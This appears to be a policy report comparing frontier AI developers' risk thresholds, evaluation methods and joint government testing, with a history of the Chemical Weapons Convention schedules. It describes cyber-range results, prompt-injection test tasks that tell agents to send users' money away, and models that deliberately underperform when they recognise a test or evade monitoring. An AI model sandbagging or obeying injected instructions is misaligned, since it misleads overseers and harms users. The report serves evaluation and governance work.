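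| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle without human intervention | None stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
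| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale with a CBRN threat | A world without generative AI |

Microsoft's high-risk level also includes meaningful uplift to someone with a scientific or technical education who wants to produce a known weapon. G42 describes a person with only introductory experience in biology, and Magic describes a non-expert who could make a viable pandemic agent. The Shanghai framework words its red line more loosely, as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and recommends specific benchmarks to go with it.

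The companies' thresholds cover fewer types of weapons than the governments' definitions. The Paris signatories, the EU and California all refer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but Anthropic's current thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats as a subject for research but sets no threshold for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with the law, explains that outsiders cannot fully study the development of nuclear weapons because much of the knowledge is classified. A common threshold for nuclear weapons would therefore depend on the governments that hold that knowledge.

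### Baselines and counts of harm

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold, even when the rest of the definition stays the same. Suppose testers give beginners a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of the work of making a weapon. With the tools of 2021, 10 in 100 succeed. With the best AI model of 2023, 25 succeed, and with the new model, 40 do. The new model adds 30 percentage points against the 2021 baseline and 15 against the 2023 one. If a government regards an increase of 20 points as meaningful, the new model crosses the threshold only against the 2021 baseline.

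Some companies use a moving baseline. Amazon's cyber threshold, for example, refers to uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools". If a competitor's model already on sale enables 38 in 100 beginners to succeed, a new model that enables 40 to succeed adds only two points. A series of companies could each release a slightly better model without crossing the threshold, even if together the models quadrupled a beginner's chance of success. A fixed baseline prevents this, but a regulator can learn little from it about how much difference one particular release would make.

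Definitions based on deaths or economic losses also set very different thresholds. OpenAI's voluntary framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its legal document uses figures close to those in the state laws, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Anthropic applies its novel-weapons threshold only to events at least as bad as COVID-19 and addresses the statutory figures in separate documents.

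OpenAI's two documents suggest that these numbers have little influence on where a developer places a capability threshold. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's legal framework has almost the same wording as the Critical tier in its voluntary one, although the legal framework's dollar figure for harm is at least a hundred times lower. A model that can attack many critical systems on its own could plausibly cause either amount of damage, so the wording may be defensible in both documents. But if OpenAI had derived each threshold from its dollar figure, the lower figure should have produced a stricter threshold.

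### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI applied its Critical cyber level for the first time in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached this level. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of developing exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones, during which Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several operating system flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

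Under the framework, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and delayed parts of the release. It then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

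Testers using Google DeepMind's wording could reach a different verdict on the same evidence. They would have to estimate how much more harm attackers would do with the model if it had no safeguards. If the model were very expensive to run and defenders used similar tools to fix flaws first, the added harm might fall short of "severe scale" even though the model could do everything in OpenAI's definition. Anterola and colleagues similarly point out that a model can reach OpenAI's lower level, High, without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

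They also find no equivalent of Critical at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Microsoft and Meta have closer matches. Part of Microsoft's own Critical level covers new strategies against hardened targets when an expert with ample resources uses the model. Astra would probably cross that threshold, because a model that can carry out such attacks alone could presumably help an expert do so. Meta's threshold for zero-days is close to the first half of OpenAI's definition, but the flaws must be ones that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find, and the model must exploit them quickly or for much less than black-market prices. OpenAI's published results do not establish whether Astra meets those conditions.

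Anthropic's voluntary policy sets no cyber capability threshold. In version 2.2, the company described the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated attacks, but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category in February 2026. According to Anthropic, the framework it published to comply with SB 53 does cover cyber offence and has a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. The company has also restricted access to a strong model, though no threshold in its voluntary policy required this. It released Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that block high-risk cyber and biological tasks, and gave Mythos 5, a version without the relevant safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners.

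An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, may have come close to meeting OpenAI's definition of the Critical level. It found thousands of high-severity flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, but finding flaws is only part of what that level requires. Still, an official who relied on the companies' labels would see one model at the highest level of danger and another with no level, although both companies had restricted access because of what their models could do.

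These differences add to the competitive pressure on developers. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company's threshold is weaker or harder to verify, others face pressure to match it.

Astra's rating also creates a problem under the EU code, which requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's published legal framework has three cyber tiers, and Astra meets the description of the highest, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth. As models improved, a common definition with a fixed top level would have the same problem.

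### Where the wording overlaps

Biological weapons offer the best basis for a common minimum. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Magic and G42 all set a threshold for models that substantially help someone with little specialist training. Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors" and the Seoul ministers' "non-state actors" would include such people, and the Shanghai red line is consistent with this. Governments could therefore agree that a model needs safeguards if it significantly helps a person with basic technical training to produce a known biological weapon. They would still have to choose a baseline and decide how much help is significant, and Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a number.

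Such a minimum would require little change from the leading companies. Anthropic already plans to maintain safeguards for models at this level, and OpenAI was preparing for its own version of the threshold in June 2025. The minimum would mainly affect developers with weaker policies and governments that have not yet specified a level.

Companies' definitions of dangerous cyberattack capabilities overlap enough to support a shared lower threshold, but not a higher one. Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, large-scale attacks on defended targets. Microsoft and Amazon also have thresholds for models that help less skilled attackers. Governments could use this overlap as a minimum if they first agreed whether to assess a model's ability or the harm it would add. The wording diverges too much for a shared threshold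 at OpenAI's Critical level, and Anthropic would have to restore a category it removed from its voluntary policy.

Companies have also moved towards measuring automated AI research by the speed of AI progress, but their figures differ. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level is that, for several months in a row, a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. On speed alone, a threefold acceleration could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Automated research is not a separate item among the four main risks in the EU code or the dangers that Zhang and colleagues list from SB 53.

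Loss of control is the most widely shared concern, but its threshold is the least settled. It appears in the EU code, the two state laws and China's official framework. OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. Its examples start with a model that underperforms on a test when told to and end with one that can evade monitoring while it gathers resources. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how much a company relies on its AI systems and what those systems can access. Two companies running the same model could therefore correctly reach different conclusions about whether it meets the threshold, if only one had given it access to the training of its successor.

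## Can a capability threshold become a test that countries score the same way?

Governments that agree on the wording of a threshold still have to agree on how to measure it. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum threshold for every company and a measurement procedure that outside auditors could repeat. Companies could still adopt stricter thresholds. For cyber and biological misuse, their method starts by estimating harm. This gives auditors a common unit for comparing Google DeepMind's threshold, which refers to added harm, with OpenAI's, which refers to ability.

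### Expected harm

The paper estimates the yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average harm from a success. Suppose criminals attack small firms 1,000 times a year, 1 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If criminals make 1,500 attempts a year after a new model becomes available, and 2 per cent succeed, the expected harm rises to $30 million.

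An analyst then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI, which leaves $20 million. The two changes reinforce each other, since more attempts alone would have added only $5 million and a higher success rate alone only $10 million. The analyst repeats the calculation for each type of attack and adds up the results.

The last step adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues assign a multiplier of 1 to a model that anyone can use over the internet. A model whose weights anyone can download gets a higher multiplier, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards. A model restricted to vetted customers gets a much lower one. If vetting reduced attackers' access to 5 per cent of the public level, the added harm in the example would fall from $20 million to $1 million. The same model could therefore be acceptable under restricted access but not as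 a download.

### A provisional figure for cyber

For the cyber baseline, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten types of attack, from phishing by unskilled criminals to the strategic compromise of a whole country's systems. They then estimate how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add.

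| How the developer releases the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access over the internet | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these figures with the $1 billion threshold in the California and New York laws. To stay below that threshold, a developer would have to reduce attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5 per cent of the public level. The comparison is loose because the laws refer to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

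Most of the inputs are guesses, as the paper acknowledges. The $500 billion total comes from outside research, but the paper sets the attempts, success rates and costs for the ten types of attack so that the results add up to that total. The number of extra attacks AI would cause and every release multiplier are also guesses. The baseline is not strictly a world without AI, because the estimate dates from early 2026, when criminals were already using AI.

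Anterola and colleagues take one important input to their harm estimate from a test. They assume that 60 per cent of additional attempts to attack large companies succeed, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, built the practice network used in the simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as small and weakly defended, so 60 per cent is probably too high for real companies. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the same chance stage by stage and get 8.4 per cent, but they don't resolve the conflict. With the lower figure, the added harm from ransomware against large companies would fall from $12 billion a year to about $1.7 billion.

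Another simplification lowers the total: the calculation counts only the additional attacks and leaves out existing attackers who would succeed more often with AI. In the invented example, this would give $10 million of added harm rather than $20 million. The authors also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI, which raises the total. They calculate that about $18 billion would remain even if better defences cancelled all the added phishing, fraud and other low-skill crime.

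They also treat the types of attack as separate, although stealing a password by phishing can be the first step in a ransomware attack. Jackson and colleagues would model such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how one event changes the probability of another. Analysts can update the network with new evidence from tests and incidents. But this method also needs many probabilities that nobody has measured, and Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting reliable estimates from experts as a limitation.

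The dollar figure barely distinguishes between models, which is a bigger problem for a common threshold. With public access, a model that never completes The Last Ones comes out at $49.9 billion, GPT-5.5 at $55.9 billion and Mythos Preview at $67.9 billion. A government that took the $1 billion limit literally would have to restrict all three. The proposed minimum therefore depends on The Last Ones instead of the dollar figure, and a model would reach it once its completion rate was distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had completed The Last Ones.

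The proposal gives each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Testers use the same harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and decide in advance how many attempts to make. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky attempt does not decide the result.

That safeguard does not work, because with the paper's Clopper–Pearson interval a single success always puts the lower end above zero, however many attempts the testers make. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would have about a 40 per cent chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 79 per cent chance in thirty. Two countries that chose different numbers of attempts could easily disagree about whether the same model triggers it. They would need to agree on the number of attempts, and preferably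 on requiring more than one success.

### Too little evidence for biology

The companies' wording overlaps most on biological weapons, but Anterola and colleagues could not produce a figure for them. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how much harm results. Experts can estimate these numbers, but there have been too few attacks to check the estimates against.

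The paper divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of getting through each. AI currently helps most with the early stages, where the main obstacle is a lack of information. The later stages depend more on materials and practical skill. Suppose a beginner has an 80 per cent chance of completing the first stage and a 1 per cent chance of completing all the others. A model that made success at the first stage certain would raise the overall chance only from 0.8 to 1 per cent. If it instead raised the chance of completing the other stages to 10 per cent, the overall chance would rise tenfold, to 8 per cent. According to the paper, laboratory automation and specialised design tools are making these later stages easier.

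The available tests cover only parts of this process or lack outside confirmation. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge, the best models score about 52 per cent and experts about 22 per cent, but a high score does not show that a beginner could do the work. Anthropic has run trials closer to the whole process. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Opus 4.5, just below the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

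Anterola and colleagues only describe what a future threshold might look like. It would apply if, for example, expert estimates implied that a model doubled an attacker's chance of success, provided most of the gain came at the difficult later stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a standard way. Governments could agree fairly soon on wording about biological weapons, but they have no test for whether a model meets it.

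### The speed of AI progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure progress instead of harm. Their proposed threshold is met when a model makes AI improve at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. They argue that this is compatible with the wording used by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's doubled rate would produce an extra year of progress over one year. OpenAI's fivefold rate must last "several months", which Anterola and colleagues interpret as three, and would produce the same extra progress in that time. Because OpenAI's version requires the extra progress sooner, they treat it as the minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted.

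An index from the research group Epoch AI measures progress by combining scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, up from 145 for a model released 134 days earlier, a rate of about 44 points a year. Two earlier Claude models give a baseline of about 16 points a year, so progress was roughly 2.7 times as fast. Mythos Preview did not reach the proposed threshold. The speedup exceeded Anthropic's factor of two, but Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly explain the increase.

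This threshold is probably the easiest for countries to score the same way, since they could use published results and release dates. They would first have to agree on the baseline years, because faster progress in those years makes the threshold harder to reach. They would also have to agree on how to treat progress that sped up for another reason, such as a large increase in computing power. The paper notes that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold. The measure is also backward-looking, since a higher score reflects improvements made before the new model was available to help with research.

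### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network has done the most to find out whether governments can test models together. Its members are institutes in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member. The Network ran joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, AISI reports. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry.

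In July 2025, the Network published the results of a third exercise, on AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods in detail. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity. Nine of the Network's members took part, and the United States is not listed among them.

For the part on fraud and leaks, participants assembled 158 tasks, mostly from public datasets, with ten new ones from Kenya. They tested a large closed-weight model and a smaller open-weight one in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks directly asked the agent to do something harmful. In others, the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. Two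 other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people then checked it.

In this exercise, an agent passed if it behaved safely, and the scoring rules show how much testers have to settle in advance. If an agent found a hidden instruction and refused the whole job, including the harmless part, the participants counted this as a failure, though another institute might reasonably have counted it as safe. The pass rate was the number of passes divided by all tasks, including those where the software broke. If the software broke in ten of 100 tasks and the agent passed 60 of the rest, the pass rate would be 60 per cent. A tester who left out the broken runs would report 67 per cent.

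Singapore ran the exercise's main tests for everyone, and the other participants reviewed the results in their own languages. This arrangement could reveal differences between languages, and between human and machine judges. It did not measure how far the institutes' scores would differ if each ran the test itself. France and South Korea also ran their own variations, but the stated aim was to understand problems of method, and the participants treated the scores as secondary. A common threshold would require several institutes to test the same model separately and publish how far their scores differed.

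Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah and colleagues separately analyze variations in prompt wording and bugs in the virtual machines used for the tests. Either can change a score even when the model stays the same.

In July 2026 the Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, put some of these lessons into its first best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026). The document is meant for outside evaluators and builds on one from NIST, the US standards agency. AISI reports that it covers how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full ability, and keep settings and scoring comparable. This is useful groundwork, but the guidance does not set a pass mark for any dangerous capability. Earlier that year, in February, AISI reported that members agreed on the need to evaluate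 whole AI systems, including their tools, but that the best way to do it was still an open question.

### A government test and a company's rating

In December 2026 a government test supported a rating that OpenAI had given its own models. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted way in.

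The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The models began with access to the network but no login details (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). They had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of a password, for the main administrator of the research systems. AISI gave them this objective and no further guidance.

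| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold for cyber capability. The results fit well with the half of OpenAI's definition that covers new attack strategies, because the models devised experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They are weaker evidence that the models meet the other half, which covers zero-day exploits in real systems.

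OpenAI had already given both models the rating before AISI published, so the test served as an outside check. Nobody had announced in advance how many successes would count as Critical, but this hardly mattered because the results were so one-sided. If GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in four of 12 runs, AISI and OpenAI could have disagreed about whether that counted as Critical.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. According to Zorz, the range had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. One important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI thought that better tools, a larger budget or human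 guidance could improve the models' results.

Irregular, another evaluator, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI and Irregular used different targets, so both may be right. The need to avoid detection may explain part of the difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on Irregular's evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent, and nobody was watching for intruders on Zero Energy. Before governments used "hardened" in a common threshold, they would need to decide whether a hardened network includes people defending it.

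How different two models appear also depends on the test. On Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. A government that had only the first test might have treated the two models alike.

### Why competent testers get different scores

The token budget has a large effect on results. Anterola and colleagues cite research in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' progress on The Last Ones by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 50 million would have recorded at most six successes instead of 12.

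Elicitation is harder to standardise than budget because it depends on the testers' skill. If every country uses the same harness, the scores are comparable, but they may be too low. A new model may need different tools to do its best, and attackers will not limit themselves to the official ones.

Leaked test items, by contrast, make a model look more capable than it is. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model got a perfect score on OpenAI's test of known flaws but only 39 per cent on the version with newer ones. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a country using the old test would judge the model very differently from one using the new test.

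Keeping tests secret reduces leaks but makes the results harder to check. OpenAI reported a score of 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on its own version of CyberGym, a test based on real software flaws. In a public study of the full set of 1,507 tasks, the best result was about 20 per cent. The two figures involve different models, tasks and harnesses. Anterola and colleagues excluded OpenAI's version from their proposal because outsiders could not compare it with other results. AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute favours a compromise in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), presents clearer reporting as a way to make results comparable. For the most dangerous capabilities, a few trusted institutes would probably still have to exchange the tests themselves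 in confidence.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anterola and colleagues raise this as a possible reason for Opus 4.6's lower result in Anthropic's biology trial. A model that deliberately did badly would receive a falsely reassuring score, and repeating the test would not help if the model recognised it every time. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's reasoning and compare its behaviour in more and less realistic settings, but neither method is certain to catch it.

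Some disagreements have simpler causes. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and later reported six. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* says the second figure came from a newer version of the model. For GPT-5.5, Yellow gives three successes in ten, while OpenAI's report gives two. With so few attempts, a difference of one could easily be luck, but it would determine whether the model passed if the pass mark were three.

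### An illustrative entry for a common list

An entry in a common list would have to settle most of these points in advance. The example below, including its numbers, is invented.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Capability | Without human help, the model gains administrative control of a hardened company network when it has only been given the goal. |
| Model tested | A named version, with its cyber safeguards switched off. |
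| Target | A secret network with no planted weakness and with active defenders. The developer has never had access to it. |
| Attempts and budget | Two institutes each make 20 attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. |
| Elicitation | Both institutes use the same tools, after two weeks of joint work to improve them for this model. |
| Scoring | An unfinished attempt is a failure, unless the equipment broke, in which case the institute repeats it. Reviewers check the logs for signs that the model recognised the test, and the institutes rerun the test in a more realistic setting if they find any. |
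| Pass mark | At least four successes in 20 at both institutes. As with the earlier cyber example, a model that passes has the dangerous capability. |
| Split result | If only one institute records four successes, a third repeats the test and its result decides. |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the test leaks or the leading models all solve it every time. |

A pass mark of four successes makes a lucky pass unlikely. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent has less than a 2 per cent chance of reaching four at a given institute, while a model with a rate of 40 per cent has about a 98 per cent chance. But for a model with a rate of 20 per cent, two institutes using identical methods would reach opposite results about 48 per cent of the time, so the entry needs a rule for split results.

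Repeating the test would cost only about $6,700 for 40 attempts, based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. The main expense would be building new networks as models master the old ones. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first Astra models to attempt it solved it every time. The review date is six months away because models improve quickly. A model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was solving a much harder range in every run.

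## How did chemical weapons negotiators decide which chemicals to list?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members, bans chemical weapons and opens parts of the chemical industry to inspection. A general rule defines what counts as a chemical weapon, while three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals members must declare and let inspectors check. Unlike any AI summit text, the convention is binding, so a member that makes a chemical weapon breaks international law.

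### The general purpose criterion and the schedules

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, count as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

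Chlorine shows why the rule depends on purpose. A waterworks may store tonnes of it, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if soldiers put it in a barrel to drop on a town, even though chlorine is on none of the schedules. The types and quantities of a chemical must also fit the stated purpose, so a government cannot make a stockpile legal just by calling it "research". A laboratory could justify a few milligrams of nerve agent for testing an antidote, but not a drum of it.

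The schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. The annex grades chemicals by the risk they pose to the convention and by how much industry uses them.

| Schedule | Main criteria | Examples | Main quantity limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High risk, or a history as a weapon; little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX | A state may hold no more than 1 tonne in total |
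| 2 | Significant risk; industry does not make it in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | A plant must declare it above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | A history as a weapon, or some other risk; industry may make it in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | A plant must declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

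Members must take these criteria "into account", which leaves room for judgement. They can put a chemical in Schedule 1 even if nobody has used it as a weapon, for example because its structure closely resembles a listed nerve agent's.

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the strictest rules for Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may keep them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may not acquire more than a tonne a year. It must make most of them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Certain other facilities may make up to 10 kg a year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare that production.

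The lower schedules mainly create reporting duties. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's national authority (NACWC), applies the Schedule 2 thresholds to what a plant site produced, processed or consumed in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the next. *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals*, from the British authority (UKNA, 2025), gives the 30-tonne threshold for Schedule 3. Some plants must also declare unscheduled organic chemicals, because the plants' equipment could make many different things (UK government, 2016). Inspectors therefore monitor some production capacity as well as chemicals known to be dangerous.

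### From a partial ban to three lists

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war but let states make and store it. Negotiators in Geneva spent more than two decades trying to ban making and storing it too. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) covers the talks up to the end of 1989.

Early drafts differed on whether to ban all chemical weapons at once. In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a complete ban with almost no international inspection. Japan suggested in 1974 that states begin by banning chemicals they could identify and check. Under its draft, the treaty could either list temporarily exempt chemicals and shorten that list over time, or list chemicals that states could not exempt and add to it. Either way, the partial ban would become complete as verification improved.

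Japan's approach would have let states legally make weapons from any chemical the ban did not yet cover. In bilateral talks between 1976 and 1980, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the convention should be comprehensive from the start. Omissions from the lists then mattered much less, because leaving a chemical off a list that only directs inspectors creates a gap in monitoring but does not make a weapon legal.

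In 1984 and 1985, negotiators argued about how to stop civilian factories from making weapons. The Soviet group wanted to end commercial production of all methyl-phosphorus compounds because some nerve agents are made from them. Western governments replied that this would interfere too much with peaceful industry. Sweden proposed sorting chemicals into three categories by how likely someone was to use them for weapons, with different rules on declaration, production and inspection for each. The final treaty has the same basic structure.

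Negotiators agreed on categories before they agreed on which chemicals belonged in them. In 1986 delegations still disagreed about whether to choose chemicals by toxicity, purpose or risk, and the final criteria combine elements of all three. In 1989 they were considering a fourth schedule, for extremely toxic chemicals that could serve as weapons but that nobody was using that way. They had not decided by the end of that year. The final treaty has only three schedules, although the Schedule 1 criteria can cover such chemicals.

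Technical experts did most of this work, with growing help from companies. Their help mattered because the schedules depend partly on commercial use, which companies knew best. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90 per cent of American production, endorsed the planned treaty in October 1987, but opposed extending the inspections and asked for protection of trade secrets. Industry groups from North America, Europe, Japan and Australia met the negotiators in June 1989 and advised them on reporting data and running inspections. Many governments also held trial inspections at their own chemical plants and compared the results in Geneva.

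Negotiators never agreed on how much of a chemical weapon would be militarily significant. Bernauer thought an agreed figure was probably impossible, because it would depend on each country's location, strategic position and view of its enemies. The treaty's quantity limits set how much a state may hold or when a plant must report, so members can apply them without agreeing on how much would threaten each of them. Countries would have the same difficulty agreeing on a common limit on risk from AI.

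### What the high-level meetings added

The Paris conference of 7 to 11 January 1989 was the largest political meeting on chemical weapons. President Reagan had proposed it after Iraq's use of these weapons in its war with Iran damaged the authority of the Geneva Protocol. Representatives of 149 states attended, including 77 ministers. Pierre Morel, the French ambassador, sent their final declaration to Geneva (Morel (1989), in *Letter Dated 27 January 1989 from the Representative of France*). They condemned the use of chemical weapons in it and called on the Geneva negotiators to "redouble" their efforts towards a global, comprehensive and verifiable ban. The participants did not list any chemicals or propose criteria for choosing them.

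The immediate effect on the talks was small. The Geneva committee increased its working groups from three to five, but Bernauer reports no significant progress in the first part of the 1989 session. The second part produced more, including the annex that combined the lists, their criteria and the rules for revising them. Representatives of 66 governments and many from industry met in Canberra that September. The industry representatives jointly promised for the first time to work with governments towards a complete ban, which later made it easier for governments to defend ratification at home.

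The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated mainly about their own weapons. In September 1989 they signed a memorandum on exchanging data about their stockpiles, with inspections in the second stage to check the figures. They had also agreed on detailed procedures for short-notice inspections. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and cut their stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each, but it never entered into force. These agreements made a treaty more credible, because the two countries had the largest declared arsenals, but they left the choice of chemicals to the negotiators in Geneva.

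A change in Soviet policy probably mattered more than any single meeting. For years the Soviet Union had resisted inspections that a suspected state could not refuse, but its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted them in August 1987. Bernauer attributes the shift mainly to changes inside the Soviet bloc. Without this shift, there would have been little point in deciding which chemicals inspectors should look for.

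In 1991 the UN General Assembly urged the negotiators to finish in 1992. The convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 1997).

The Paris declaration of 1989 and the Seoul ministers' pledge of 2024 were both political requests for technical work. The 1989 request went to an existing committee in Geneva, which had a chairman and a draft treaty it had been revising since 1984. The Seoul ministers had no comparable committee or draft for their thresholds.

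### How members change the schedules

*Article XV*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out two procedures for amending the convention. The ordinary one is easy to block. A third of the members must support holding a special conference. There, a majority of all members must vote for the amendment, and none may vote against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

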